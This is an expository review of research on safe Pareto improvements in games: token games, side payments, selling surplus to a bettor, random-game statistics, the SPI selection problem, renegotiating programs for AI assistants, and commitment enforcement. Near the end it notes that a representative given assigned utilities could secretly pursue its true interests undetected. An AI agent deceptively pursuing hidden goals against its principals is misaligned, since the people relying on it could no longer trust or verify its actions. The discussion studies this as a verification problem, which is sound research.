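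*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on another version of Chicken. If only Player 2 drives straight, the players get (1, 2). If only Player 1 does, they get (2, 0). They get 0 each if both swerve and −10 each if they crash. Before the game, Player 1 promises Player 2 a payment of 20 if Player 1 swerves and Player 2 drives straight. That outcome would now give Player 1 −19, which is worse than a crash, so driving straight strictly dominates swerving for Player 1. Player 2's best response is then to swerve, and Player 1 gets 2 without ever paying the 20. If Player 2 would have won by default, the promise reduces Player 2's payoff from 2 to 0 and the total from 3 to 2.

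Similar problems arise when one player advises another. Geffner found that if both players commit to payments at the same time, their total utility can be lower than in any equilibrium of the original game.

A token game avoids this because the players agree on all the payments at once, and none applies unless everyone signs. Geffner and colleagues instead have players promise small, capped payments over several rounds, which continue only as long as everyone consents. If someone deviates, the others can stop and play an equilibrium that is worse for that player. With few exceptions, this can achieve any payoffs that maximize the players' total and leave everyone better off than a given equilibrium. However, the players need an equilibrium to start from, and disagreement about which one to use is the problem SPIs are meant to avoid.

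### Selling the surplus to an outside bettor

Even with payments, the mediator can't always carry out the outcome with the highest total and let the players keep everything. After two Token Dares, for example, it has to leave the drivers badly off, or they would have less reason to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's third method lets the players profit from the surplus by selling it before they play. It works as follows:

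1. The players create a security, a contract that pays its holder an amount that depends on the token outcome.
2. They commit to carrying out an outcome with the highest total, whatever they announce in the token game.
3. They pay the holder the difference between that total and the total of the matching default outcome. They also pay each other so that each is left with exactly their default payoff.
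4. Before playing, they sell the security to an outsider, the bettor, and divide the price equally.

If *n* players sell the security for *x*, each player's new payoff is *v* + *x*/*n*. This payoff has slope 1 in *v*, so the stakes are the same as in the original game. Unlike the surplus, the price doesn't depend on what the players do, so they can keep the money without changing their incentives.

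In Symmetric Chicken, the highest total is 6, and the total after a crash is −18. The security pays 6 − (−18) = 24 if both drivers announce Token Dare, and nothing otherwise. The mediator can have both drivers swerve in every case. If only Player 1 announces Token Dare, Player 2 pays 2 to Player 1, which turns (3, 3) into (5, 1). If both announce it, each driver pays 12 to the bettor and ends up at −9 without a crash.

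A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability 1/6, values the security at 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. At that price, each driver receives an extra 1/3:

| What the drivers announce | Paid to the bettor | Drivers' payoffs, including the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce Token Dare | 24 | −8.67, −8.67 |
| Only Player 1 announces Token Dare | 0 | 5.33, 1.33 |
| Only Player 2 announces Token Dare | 0 | 1.33, 5.33 |
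| Both announce Token Swerve | 0 | 3.33, 3.33 |

A bettor who puts the chance of two Token Dares at 1 in 100 would pay up to 0.24. The deal is still an SPI, although each driver gains just 0.12.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that this method works for almost every game. They assume that the bettor considers all the surviving outcomes possible, and only those, and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless every surviving outcome already has the highest total in the table. If some surviving outcome has a lower total, the security pays out in at least one case that the bettor considers possible, so the bettor will buy it. Even a very cautious bettor should be willing to pay a little, because the holder can never lose more than the purchase price.

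### How much the players gain from the sale

If the bettor pays the full expected value of the security, the players' expected total under the bettor's forecast equals the highest total in the game, because they always carry out an outcome with that total and expect to pay the bettor exactly as much as they received. In Symmetric Chicken, the drivers' expected total in the mixed equilibrium rises from 16/3 to 6. Several bettors with the same beliefs would bid the price up to the full value in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

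In the Seaway Dispute, the security would pay 3 after two announcements, 2 if only one country chose the navy and 27 if both did. If each country chooses the navy with probability 3/13, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the security is worth 51/13, or about 3.92. The sale compares with the earlier payoff map as follows:

| Default payoffs | With 0.6*v* + 2 | With the security sold for 3.92 |
|---|---|---|
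| 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 6.96, 1.96 |
| 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1.96, 6.96 |
| −10, −10 | −4, −4 | −8.04, −8.04 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff is 3.5 with the sale and 2.92 with the earlier map. A country that is sure it will win also does better with the sale. But if both countries choose the navy, the sale helps them much less than the map does.

The bettor makes an ordinary bet and doesn't get a safe improvement. In Symmetric Chicken, the bettor pays 2/3 for a 1 in 36 chance of receiving 24. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the arrangement as insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed amount at the start and pay out if things go badly. They think the bettor can acceptably rely on a forecast, since an outsider has no stake in the game and so no reason to misstate beliefs about it for bargaining purposes. The bettor might still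 offer less out of concern that the players know more about their plans than an outsider can.

### Conditions for a safe sale

The sale must not affect how the players play the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions to ensure this.

They first assume that the players commit to nothing before the sale except the token game. Otherwise, players could raise the price by making bad outcomes more likely. If both drivers bound themselves to Token Dare, the security would certainly pay 24. The drivers could sell it for 24 and end up with 3 each, but a driver who would have won 5 by default would be worse off.

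The bettor must also have no influence on play. In *K-Implementation* (2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz show how an outsider can steer a game by promising payments for certain outcomes, some of which the outsider may never have to make. In Symmetric Chicken, the bettor who holds the security has a strong reason to try this. Suppose the bettor promises each driver 10.5 if both announce Token Dare. Against a Token Dare, a driver then gets 1.5 from daring and 1 from swerving, before sale proceeds. Daring is already better against a Token Swerve, so it becomes strictly dominant. Both drivers dare, and the bettor collects 24, pays out 21 and makes a profit of 2.33 after the purchase price. Each driver gets 1.83, including sale proceeds, which is far less than the 5 that one of them might have won.

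Economists have raised the same concern about outsiders who receive money when a team does badly. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that such schemes are rare partly because the outsider may misbehave. Baliga and Sjöström are more optimistic. In one of their models, the outsider can secretly report collusion to an impartial judge, who punishes the other colluder, so nobody wants to collude. This works only if the colluders can't write better contracts than the whole group can. A token game would need a similar safeguard, or a bettor who can't contact the players.

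Finally, the players must not learn anything about each other from the price. Suppose the security sells for 2.4, which suggests that the bettor puts the chance of two Token Dares at 10%. If the drivers are equally likely to dare and choose independently, each has about a 32% chance of daring. This is well above the threshold of 1/6, so a driver who trusted the bettor would swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore suggest leaving the money with a neutral party and revealing the price only after play. The drivers don't need to know the amount, because adding the same constant to all their payoffs doesn't change which choice is better.

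The scheme also relies on the same assumptions about payments. Each driver must be able to pay 12 after two Token Dares, and paying it must be as bad as going from 3 to −9. If a crash could kill the drivers, perhaps no payment would be bad enough. If each driver can pay at most 3, the mediator has to arrange a real crash with probability 3/4, and the security pays only 6. The sale is then still an SPI, but its expected value in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2/3 to 1/6. Utility must be linear in money here too, because otherwise the proceeds might make a driver rich enough to mind the payment less.

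### Swapping securities between two groups

The players may not find an outsider willing to make a forecast. In that case, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they swap securities with another group playing a separate game, instead of selling them. Each group commits to paying its surplus to the other.

Suppose two pairs of drivers each play Symmetric Chicken. If both drivers in the first pair announce Token Dare, they transfer 24 units of utility to the second pair, 12 to each driver. The second pair makes the same commitment to the first. Neither pair charges for its commitment, so the exchange can't leave anyone worse off, and each pair gains if the other would have crashed. The drivers' choices don't affect what they receive from the other pair, so their reasons for choosing between the tokens don't change.

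The swap doesn't require anyone to make a forecast. But the gain is uncertain, and a pair receives nothing if the other pair avoids a crash. The two groups also have to stay independent. If all four drivers agreed to announce Token Dare, each would give up 12 and receive 12, and all would end up with 3. As with a direct agreement on (3, 3), a driver who would have won by default would get 2 less.

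## How often improvements exist and how players choose among them

Players can use a linear program to check whether their game has a suitable payoff map. To learn how common such games are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, repeatedly removed strictly dominated actions, and searched each game for eight kinds of SPI.

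For each kind, they also recorded the largest expected gain in the two players' total payoff, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. The mean gain below counts a game without an SPI as zero. The last column divides this mean by the share of games that have an SPI.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain, all games | Mean gain, games with an SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SPI | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0.58 |
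| Simple SPI with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 0.51 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 0.33 |
| Assigned utilities | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Assigned utilities with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| Assigned utilities with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0.44 |

Copied actions let the representatives assign different utilities to several versions of the same action. The sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of 46.2% to 46.5% for token games with payments. A further 70,000 games with normally distributed payoffs gave similar results.

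A token game can achieve every simple SPI, so the 9.0% for plain token games includes the 7.5% in the first row. Without payments or burning, therefore, only about 1.5% of games can be improved by payoffs that vary with play but not by a single payoff profile. With payments, a further 36% can be improved this way, although the typical gain is smaller.

### Why the size of the game matters

Most of these methods need dominated actions. Without them, two-player token games that don't use payments are limited to simple SPIs, which then require one outcome that is best for both players. In a random *n* by *n* game with no dominated actions, the chance of such an outcome is 1 in *n*², or 11% for a 3 by 3 game and about 1% for a 9 by 9 game. Assigned utilities without copied actions or payments can't help, because the representatives have no spare actions.

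Dominated actions become rare as games grow, because the better action has to win against everything the other player might do. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, study how quickly this happens. In an *n* by *n* game, one given action strictly dominates another with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, and each player has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of actions. The chance that either player has a dominated action is therefore at most

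2*n*(*n* − 1)/2<sup>*n*</sup>.

Dominance can reduce at most 66% of 7 by 7 games, 44% of 8 by 8 games and 28% of 9 by 9 games. It can reduce about 78% of 3 by 3 games. The shares in the table therefore average over small games, most of which dominance can reduce, and large ones, most of which it can't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld stopped at 9 by 9 partly because dominance can reduce so few large games. They left out 2 by 2 games because any that can be reduced shrink to a single outcome, and a token game then has no advantage over a simple SPI.

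Token games with payments depend less on dominance. Even when no action is dominated, an improvement exists if the outcome with the highest total payoff also gives one player their best payoff (or, in rare cases, their worst). With independent uniform payoffs, the outcome with the highest total is best for at least one player in about 69% of 3 by 3 tables and 26% of 9 by 9 tables. This chance falls as tables get larger, but more slowly than the chance that an action is dominated.

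However, a larger table is more likely to contain a very good outcome, so the average highest total rises from about 1.6 in a 3 by 3 game to 1.86 in a 9 by 9 game. The mediator therefore has more to distribute in the games where a map exists.

The experiments leave out sales to an outside bettor. If a willing bettor exists, a sale can improve almost every random game except those that reduce to a single outcome with the highest total payoff.

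### Dominance by randomised strategies

Sometimes no single action dominates another, but a randomised strategy does. Suppose one action pays 4 whatever the other player does, a second pays 10 or 0, and a third pays 0 or 10 in the opposite cases. Choosing between the second and third by a coin toss gives an expected 5 in either case, which beats the first. If players also avoid actions dominated in this way, more games have an SPI:

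| Method | Share with ordinary dominance | Share with mixed dominance | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SPI | 7.5% | 10.0% | 33% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 13.5% | 49% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 16.4% | 54% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% | 11% |
| Assigned utilities | 6.4% | 8.5% | 32% |

Across all eight methods, the relative increases range from 11.35% to 54.07%, though the paper's main text gives 11.3% to 53.4%. The mean gains also rise, by 10% to 31%.

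Eliminating more actions doesn't help in every game. If the only remaining outcome is best for both players, there is nothing to improve, whereas the weaker assumption might have left a bad outcome that an SPI could replace.

The larger shares also rely on more demanding reasoning by the players. Alon and colleagues cite evidence that people find it much harder to recognise actions dominated by randomised strategies than ordinary dominance. Even ordinary dominance can be difficult if it takes several rounds of elimination. They analysed data that Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang had collected from people playing 200 random 3 by 3 games, and found that people usually chose the equilibrium action if finding it took one or two rounds, but did so much less often if it took three or more.

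### What random payoffs can say about real disputes

The experiments tested every method on the same games, so they are good evidence about which methods apply more widely. The shares are much weaker evidence of how many real disputes have an SPI.

In a random game, the players' payoffs at an outcome are independent of each other, whereas in a dispute over territory, one side's gain is usually the other's loss, and fighting is bad for both. The harm from fighting gives a mediator something to improve, but the opposed interests limit how much it can give one side without hurting the other. It is hard to tell which matters more without a sample of real disputes.

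Exact ties are far more common in real disputes than in random games, where they practically never occur. If two sides are dividing a fixed sum, many outcomes have the same total. Such ties rule out an SPI with payments in Symmetric Chicken, so the 46.3% may be too optimistic for disputes about division. That figure also assumes that payments are lossless, and it includes games where the possible gain is very small.

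On the other hand, the random games may contain too few dominated actions. Real players have many options that nobody would bother to list in a payoff table, such as conceding everything at once. An analyst who leaves these options out may conclude that a game has no SPI, even though a binding agreement could use them to create one. For example, adding Concede to Symmetric Chicken made a token game with payments possible.

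### The SPI selection problem

If a game has several SPIs, the players have to choose one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem and illustrate it with an extension of the Demand Game, in which two countries might go to war over an oil-rich desert. Suppose each country has a second unarmed way to demand the desert, and if both use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The countries can then replace war with either the original unarmed standoff or annexation by Aliceland. Both replacements are safe, but Aliceland prefers annexation and Bobbesia prefers the standoff.

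Sometimes a player can't tell which SPI it prefers. If one SPI mainly improves on war and another mainly improves on the other outcomes, comparing them requires the probabilities of those outcomes, which SPIs were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the Seaway Dispute, the countries' choice of map depends heavily on these probabilities. If both countries consider all four surviving outcomes equally likely, they both like the map 0.6*v* + 2 best among the token games without payments.

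Suppose instead that each country is sure it will win the standoff. Country 1's favourite map adds 2 to its own payoffs and leaves Country 2's unchanged, so Country 1 expects 7 instead of 5. Country 2 wants the reverse. They can't have both. If only one country sends its navy, adding 2 to both countries' payoffs would require a total of 9, and the mediator can deliver at most 7. If they compromise on 1.08*v* + 0.8, each expects to gain 1.2.

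### How often the players' favourites differ

Sauerberg and Oesterheld sorted the random games into four groups. Some games have no SPI, and some have SPIs that can strictly benefit only one player. Both players can gain in the other two groups. They favour the same SPI in one and face a bargaining problem in the other. The paper measures an SPI's value to a player as the player's expected gain if all surviving outcomes are equally likely.

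| Method | No SPI | Only one player can gain | Favourites coincide | Genuine bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SPI | 92.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Simple SPI with payments | 89.9% | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Plain token game | 91.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burning | 89.4% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 53.7% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Assigned utilities | 93.6% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
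| Assigned utilities with copied actions | 92.6% | 0% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Assigned utilities with payments | 87.9% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |

Token games with payments look much less dominant if we count only games where both players can strictly gain. They make this possible in 13.3% of games, compared with 12.1% for assigned utilities with payments and 8.0% for plain token games. In another 33% of games, or 71% of those where token games with payments offer an SPI, only one player can strictly gain. Burning adds only games in which one player benefits, as the theory predicts.

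A one-sided SPI leaves the players nothing to bargain over, but it also gives one of them no reason to sign. The player who gains can't pay the other to sign without risking a loss. In Asymmetric Chicken, for example, only Player 1 can gain, and paying Player 2 a fixed fee to sign would leave Player 1 worse off whenever default play would have given Player 1 the full 6.

For the genuine bargaining problems, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much a player gets as a share of that player's largest possible gain. The concession ratio is the share a player can still get if the other player gets their favourite SPI. The compromise ratio is the share a player gets at the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. When both countries in the Seaway Dispute are sure of victory, the concession ratio is 0 and the compromise ratio is 60%. The averages in the random games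 were:

| Method | Concession ratio | Compromise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple SPI | 14% | 67% |
| Simple SPI with payments | 10% | 55% |
| Plain token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 14% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 9% | 62% |
| Assigned utilities | 46% | 82% |
| Assigned utilities with copied actions | 75% | 92% |
| Assigned utilities with payments | 7% | 54% |

Payments make the choice harder because they let the players shift gains between themselves. But a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, since payments can also raise the maximum used to calculate the ratio.

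Assigned utilities without payments cause the least conflict, probably because players have only a limited number of SPIs to disagree about. The ratios for this method come from relatively few games (759 for the basic version). Replacing the Nash solution with three other standard bargaining solutions made little difference for any method.

These figures probably understate the difficulty, because they are based on players who both consider the surviving outcomes equally likely and know how much each SPI is worth to the other. In the Seaway Dispute, the countries favour the same SPI with equal likelihoods, but their favourites conflict if both are overconfident.

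### Whether the disagreement has been solved or moved

Players may insist on incompatible SPIs, which brings back part of the original disagreement. The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the main reasons why players might not end up using an SPI. Which map a country prefers depends on how it expects the game to go, and it may again misstate this forecast to get a better deal.

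Disagreement over which SPI to choose is less dangerous, though. When two countries both expect to win the seaway, no single payoff profile is acceptable to both, but every SPI is under the two assumptions about play. They may still disagree about who gains more, but a country that gives way does no worse than it would have by default.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that a player can accept whatever SPI the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The concession ratio indicates what such a player would gain. In the random games with genuine bargaining, this averaged 15% of the player's largest possible gain with plain token games and 9% with payments. The gain is modest, but the player doesn't have to win an argument to get it. Someone still has to propose an SPI, since two players who both wait for a proposal won't agree on one. In a symmetric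 game, a symmetric SPI is a natural proposal.

If the players don't agree on an improvement, they play as they would have by default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, for example, each renegotiation program carries out its default plan unless both programs propose the same improvement. The paper also partly solves the selection problem. It shows that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players will agree at least on improvements that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome (the Pareto meet minimum).

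If the players fail to settle on an improvement, they fall back on default play and lose only the improvement they could have had, though that loss can be large. If both countries insist on their favourite map and then send their navies, each gets −10 instead of the −4 that 0.6*v* + 2 would have given them.

This also assumes that the failed negotiation doesn't affect how they play afterwards. A country that insists on the map that is best for it if it wins the standoff hints that it plans to send its navy. Its rival might back down as a result, or might send its own navy to show that it can't be intimidated. Either way, the countries may no longer play as they would have if nobody had proposed an SPI. They could avoid this by using a rule to choose the map, set before either reveals which one it prefers, but they would still have to agree on the rule.

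## Why players would accept the mediator and how its promises are enforced

An SPI leaves every player at least as well off as default play. But refusing to sign doesn't always lead back to default play, so a player also needs to know what will happen if it refuses. The consequences of refusing may matter little in the token game for the Seaway Dispute. The agreement binds nobody until both countries sign, so if a refusal has no other effects, both should prefer to sign regardless of what they believe about default play, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue.

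But being known to accept improvements could invite harder bargaining. DiGiovanni argues that a rival that also takes part might demand more because conflict has become less damaging, and that one that stays out might do so too, for example because it sees willingness to compromise as weakness. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, adds that a player might opt out to signal aggressiveness.

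A player may also have an option that is better than both default play and the SPI. Under the map 0.6*v* + 2, no country gets more than 5 from the token game. A country that could send its navy first, irrevocably and in plain view, would get 5 for certain if its rival then backed down. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with identifying this gap in the case for SPIs, which is that an arrangement can be better than the default without being better than every alternative.

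### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask when each player would choose to take part without any joint agreement. They replace the mediator with computer programs. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing an action. Each player chooses the program with the highest expected utility given their beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong.

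Their example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot. A meeting in Slot 1 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, and a meeting in Slot 2 is worth 1 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2. A meeting in Slot 3 is worth 1 to each of them, and if they don't meet, both get 0.

Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 has probably submitted a flexible program, which chooses Slot 1 if the other program is "always Slot 1" and chooses Slot 2 otherwise. Player 1 gives this probability *q* and expects Player 2's program to always choose Slot 2 otherwise. Then "always Slot 1" is worth 3*q* to Player 1, while giving in with "always Slot 2" is worth 1, so insisting is better if *q* is above 1/3. If Player 2 reasons the same way, both insist and never meet.

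A renegotiation program can prevent this. It contains a default program and a rule that replaces some outcomes with Pareto improvements. The paper's Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' replacement rules to that outcome. If they give the same result, play your part of it.
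4. If they give different results, play your part of the default outcome.

Suppose both players keep their stubborn defaults but add a rule that replaces any mismatch with Slot 3. The programs compute that the defaults would choose Slots 1 and 2, check that both rules give Slot 3, and choose it. Each player gets 1 instead of 0. This is a default remapping in which the defaults can be read from the code.

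### Why willingness to renegotiate might be punished

Whether Player 1 gains by adding such a rule depends on how Player 2's program reacts to it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that renegotiation won't be punished: if two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default program. There are then three cases:

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the result is the same as without the rule.
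- If it does but the two rules disagree, both programs fall back on their defaults, and again nothing changes.
- If the rules agree, the new outcome is at least as good for both players.

Adding the rule therefore never lowers a player's expected utility. To conclude that players will add it, the paper also assumes that they choose to renegotiate when indifferent.

The flexible program in the Scheduling Game shows why the assumption about punishment matters. Read literally, it gives in only to a program whose code is exactly "always Slot 1". If Player 1 wraps that program in a renegotiation program, the code no longer matches, so the flexible program chooses Slot 2 and Player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. To satisfy the assumption, the flexible program would have to check the default inside the wrapper and give in if that default is "always Slot 1".

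### The Pareto meet minimum

Algorithm 1 works only if both players choose the same replacement, which brings back the SPI selection problem. The paper's Algorithm 2 lets each program name a set of acceptable improvements on the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks a Pareto optimal point in the overlap. If they don't, the programs carry out their defaults. The players still have to use the same selection rule, but a player who dislikes the rule can compensate by naming a different set. Agreeing on a rule is therefore more like agreeing on a programming language than like bargaining.

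With these programs, the players can secure at least the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the Scheduling Game, if lotteries are available, the Pareto optimal outcomes lie on the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff on this line is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

Suppose the players' defaults would lead to (0, 0). Player 1 adds to its set all the outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 anything from 1 to 3. Player 2 adds all the outcomes that give Player 1 exactly 1 and Player 2 anything from 1 to 3. These additions overlap at (1, 1), so neither player can end up with less than 1.

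Adding these outcomes doesn't give Player 2 a reason to bargain harder, because none of them gives Player 2 more than the 1 it would get by accepting Player 1's favourite slot. Adding (2, 2) would be riskier. Player 2 could then reject everything that gives it less than 2, and Player 1 would lose the chance of getting 3.

The additions also have to depend on the other program. Suppose the two sets already overlap at (2.4, 0.8), the expected payoffs from an 80% chance of meeting in Slot 1 and a 20% chance of not meeting. If Player 1 added (1, 1) regardless, the selection rule might choose it, and Player 1 would lose 1.4. So Player 1's program first calculates what would happen without the addition. Here it would add only outcomes that give Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 at least 2.4.

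DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that each player weakly prefers to extend its set in this way, whatever program it would otherwise have used. They again assume that the extension won't be punished and that players extend their sets when indifferent. The proof also requires the selection rule to be consistent in a natural sense. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the rule's original choice, its new choice must also be at least as good for everyone as the original.

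How much this guarantee is worth depends on the game. In Symmetric Chicken, the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), far better than a crash at (−9, −9). In the Seaway Dispute, the Pareto optimal payoffs run from (10, −10) to (−10, 10), so the Pareto meet minimum is (−10, −10), which is what the countries get if both send their navies in the reduced game. The guarantee rules out the full-scale war that follows if both send their navies to claim the full seaway, but the countries would not have fought that war by default.

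### Why the guarantee can't be higher

The paper shows that players may still end up barely above the Pareto meet minimum even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly and have to improve on the last result each time.

Suppose Player 1 in the Scheduling Game is nearly sure that Player 2 will eventually accept an outcome that gives Player 1 a payoff of 2.99. Player 2 gets at most 1.01 from such an outcome, so Player 1 sees no reason to offer more and raises its offers towards 1.01 in tiny steps. If Player 2 believes the same about Player 1, it never offers Player 1 more than 1.01 either. Each round brings a small improvement, but they finish with at most 1.01 each when they could have had 2 each.

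Both players are wrong about each other, but their beliefs satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that those assumptions guarantee nothing higher in games of this kind. Players with more accurate or more modest expectations can do much better.

### Open problems with the result

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda is about AI systems that might be able to make such commitments, for example by deploying agents bound to instructions that others can audit. DiGiovanni, who helped prove the theorem, lists several of its weaknesses in the agenda.

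First, it assumes that players commit simultaneously, or at least independently. A player who can commit first and announce it may be able to influence what the others commit to. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but that he and his colleagues still need to check it more carefully.

The assumption about punishment is harder to defend. The argument for it is that a player who bargains harder against those who accept improvements would lose the fallback those players offer, which defeats the purpose of bargaining harder. But this argument works only if players can respond to details of each other's programs. A player might respond more crudely, for example to whether the other accepts improvements at all. A player who has opted out has no fallback to lose, and might demand more from everyone who hasn't.

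Algorithm 2 makes this worse, and DiGiovanni writes that it "should be reworked". It offers the fallback to any program that uses the same general method of renegotiation, however aggressive that program is. In the Scheduling Game, Player 2 could respond to Player 1's extended set by refusing every outcome that gives Player 2 less than 1, because (1, 1) would still be available. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions are less believable for a program that makes this offer unconditionally. The natural fix is to withdraw the offer from anyone who bargains harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

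Each player must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done against programs it never meets. For example, Player 1 can't tell whether Player 2 is punishing it for being willing to renegotiate without knowing how Player 2's program would have treated Player 1's default program. One possible way around this is for a player to give its representative a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to draw threats away from what the player really cares about. Others might then need to check only that the goal has changed. DiGiovanni treats this as a question for research.

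### Demands that don't depend on the improvement

The two conditions described earlier, participation independence and foreknowledge independence, are meant to stop players from raising their demands in expectation of an SPI. The player in DiGiovanni's example meets only the first condition. It demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't.

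Suppose the counterpart demands 50%. Given the first player's demand for 60%, the counterpart is better off accepting the SPI than refusing it, because refusing wouldn't lower that demand. This is the argument for participation independence. But if the first player had never expected an SPI, both would have demanded 50%, there would have been no conflict, and the counterpart would have done better than it does under the SPI.

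DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, but he notes one advantage. A player that meets this condition makes the same demands it would make without an SPI to rely on, so if others refuse to take part, at least the prospect of an SPI hasn't made conflict with them more likely.

Renegotiation programs meet the first condition in the paper's setting, because the players choose their programs independently and each program makes its default demand either way. But they don't necessarily meet the second. If the programs in Symmetric Chicken replace a crash with the Pareto meet minimum, (1, 1), a driver whose rival dares gets 1 whether she dares or swerves. Daring no longer carries any risk, so a driver who foresees this has good reason to choose "always Dare" as her default.

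A token game with a positive affine map doesn't create this temptation. In the Seaway Dispute, a country that knows about the token game prefers the navy only if its rival's chance of choosing the navy is below 3/13, as in the original game. But the map preserves preferences only among the choices in the table, so a country that expects a token game might still build a different number of ships or make different threats years earlier.

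### Sealed announcements and shared dice

Once the players have agreed on a token game, they need to announce their labels simultaneously and draw the lottery honestly. If two countries are meeting in one room, they can write their labels on pieces of paper and turn them over at the same time. If they are far apart, they can use a cryptographic commitment. Each country combines its label with a long random string and sends its rival a digital fingerprint of the result. After both fingerprints have arrived, each country reveals its label and string, and the other checks that they match the fingerprint. Without the random string, a country could compute the fingerprints of both labels and see which one matched its rival's.

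Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest running the lottery with cryptographic coin flipping or a public source of randomness. Suppose only Country 1 wrote Token PN, so the lottery must select (FN, FA) with probability ⅔ and (FA, FN) with probability ⅓. Each country seals a number from 0 to 2. They then open both numbers, add them and divide by 3. A remainder of 0 or 1 means (FN, FA), and a remainder of 2 means (FA, FN). If either country picks its number at random, all three remainders are equally likely whatever number the other picks, so neither has to trust the other to be fair.

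The country that opens its number second knows the result before its rival does. If Country 2 could force one new draw by refusing to open its number when it didn't like the result, it would avoid (FN, FA) more often. Its expected payoff would rise from 2 to 4, and Country 1's would fall from 5 to 3, below its default payoff. The rule can prevent this by treating a refusal as the result that the refusing country likes least.

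Refusing to reveal a label is harder to deal with. If the rule treats a refusal as Token PA, a country that wrote Token PN and sees its rival's Token PN can refuse and get 2 instead of −4. If the rule treats it as Token PN, a country that wrote Token PA and sees its rival's Token PA can refuse and get 5 instead of 3.2. A country gains less by refusing under the second version, so the countries could combine that version with a deposit that they forfeit by refusing, worth more than the gain of 1.8. A person or a piece of software would have to hold the deposit.

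### Checking actions instead of motives

After the draw, the countries still have to do what it prescribes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment ex post verifiable if the other players or an outside observer can tell from the game whether a player has kept it. They argue that this is close to necessary for any external enforcement, since a court can't punish a breach that nobody can detect. Shared dice also help with verification, because if a country drew the lottery in private, its rival would see only the outcome and couldn't verify the odds from it.

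Other ways to achieve an SPI require more:

| Arrangement | What the other players must be able to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Token game | That the players carried out the outcome the rule and the draw prescribe | After play |
| Assigned utilities | Which goals a representative is really pursuing | While it decides |
| Renegotiating programs | How a program responds to others, including ones it never meets | Before play |

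A token game doesn't require anyone to know a player's motives or read its code. The rule applies in the same way whether a country writes Token PN out of greed, fear or habit. By contrast, a representative with assigned utilities can secretly pursue its true interests without ever taking an action that proves it is doing so.

Detection is useful only if the penalty for a breach outweighs the gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention reputation and legal contracts as possible sources of penalties. The payoff table shows how large these would have to be in the Seaway Dispute:

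| Outcome drawn | Country 1's gain from breaking its promise | Country 2's gain from breaking its promise |
|---|---|---|
| (FN, FA) | 2 | 11 |
| (FA, FN) | 11 | 2 |
| (PA, PA) | 3 | 3 |
| (PN, PN) | 10 | 10 |

If the draw is (FN, FA), Country 2 is supposed to announce a full claim and accept −1. If it claimed only the disputed part instead, it would get 10, and Country 1 would fall from 8 to −10. To deter this, the penalty must exceed 11, more than twice the 5 a country gets for winning the standoff by default. A country that doubts its rival would suffer such a penalty has good reason not to sign, even though the payoff map is sound.

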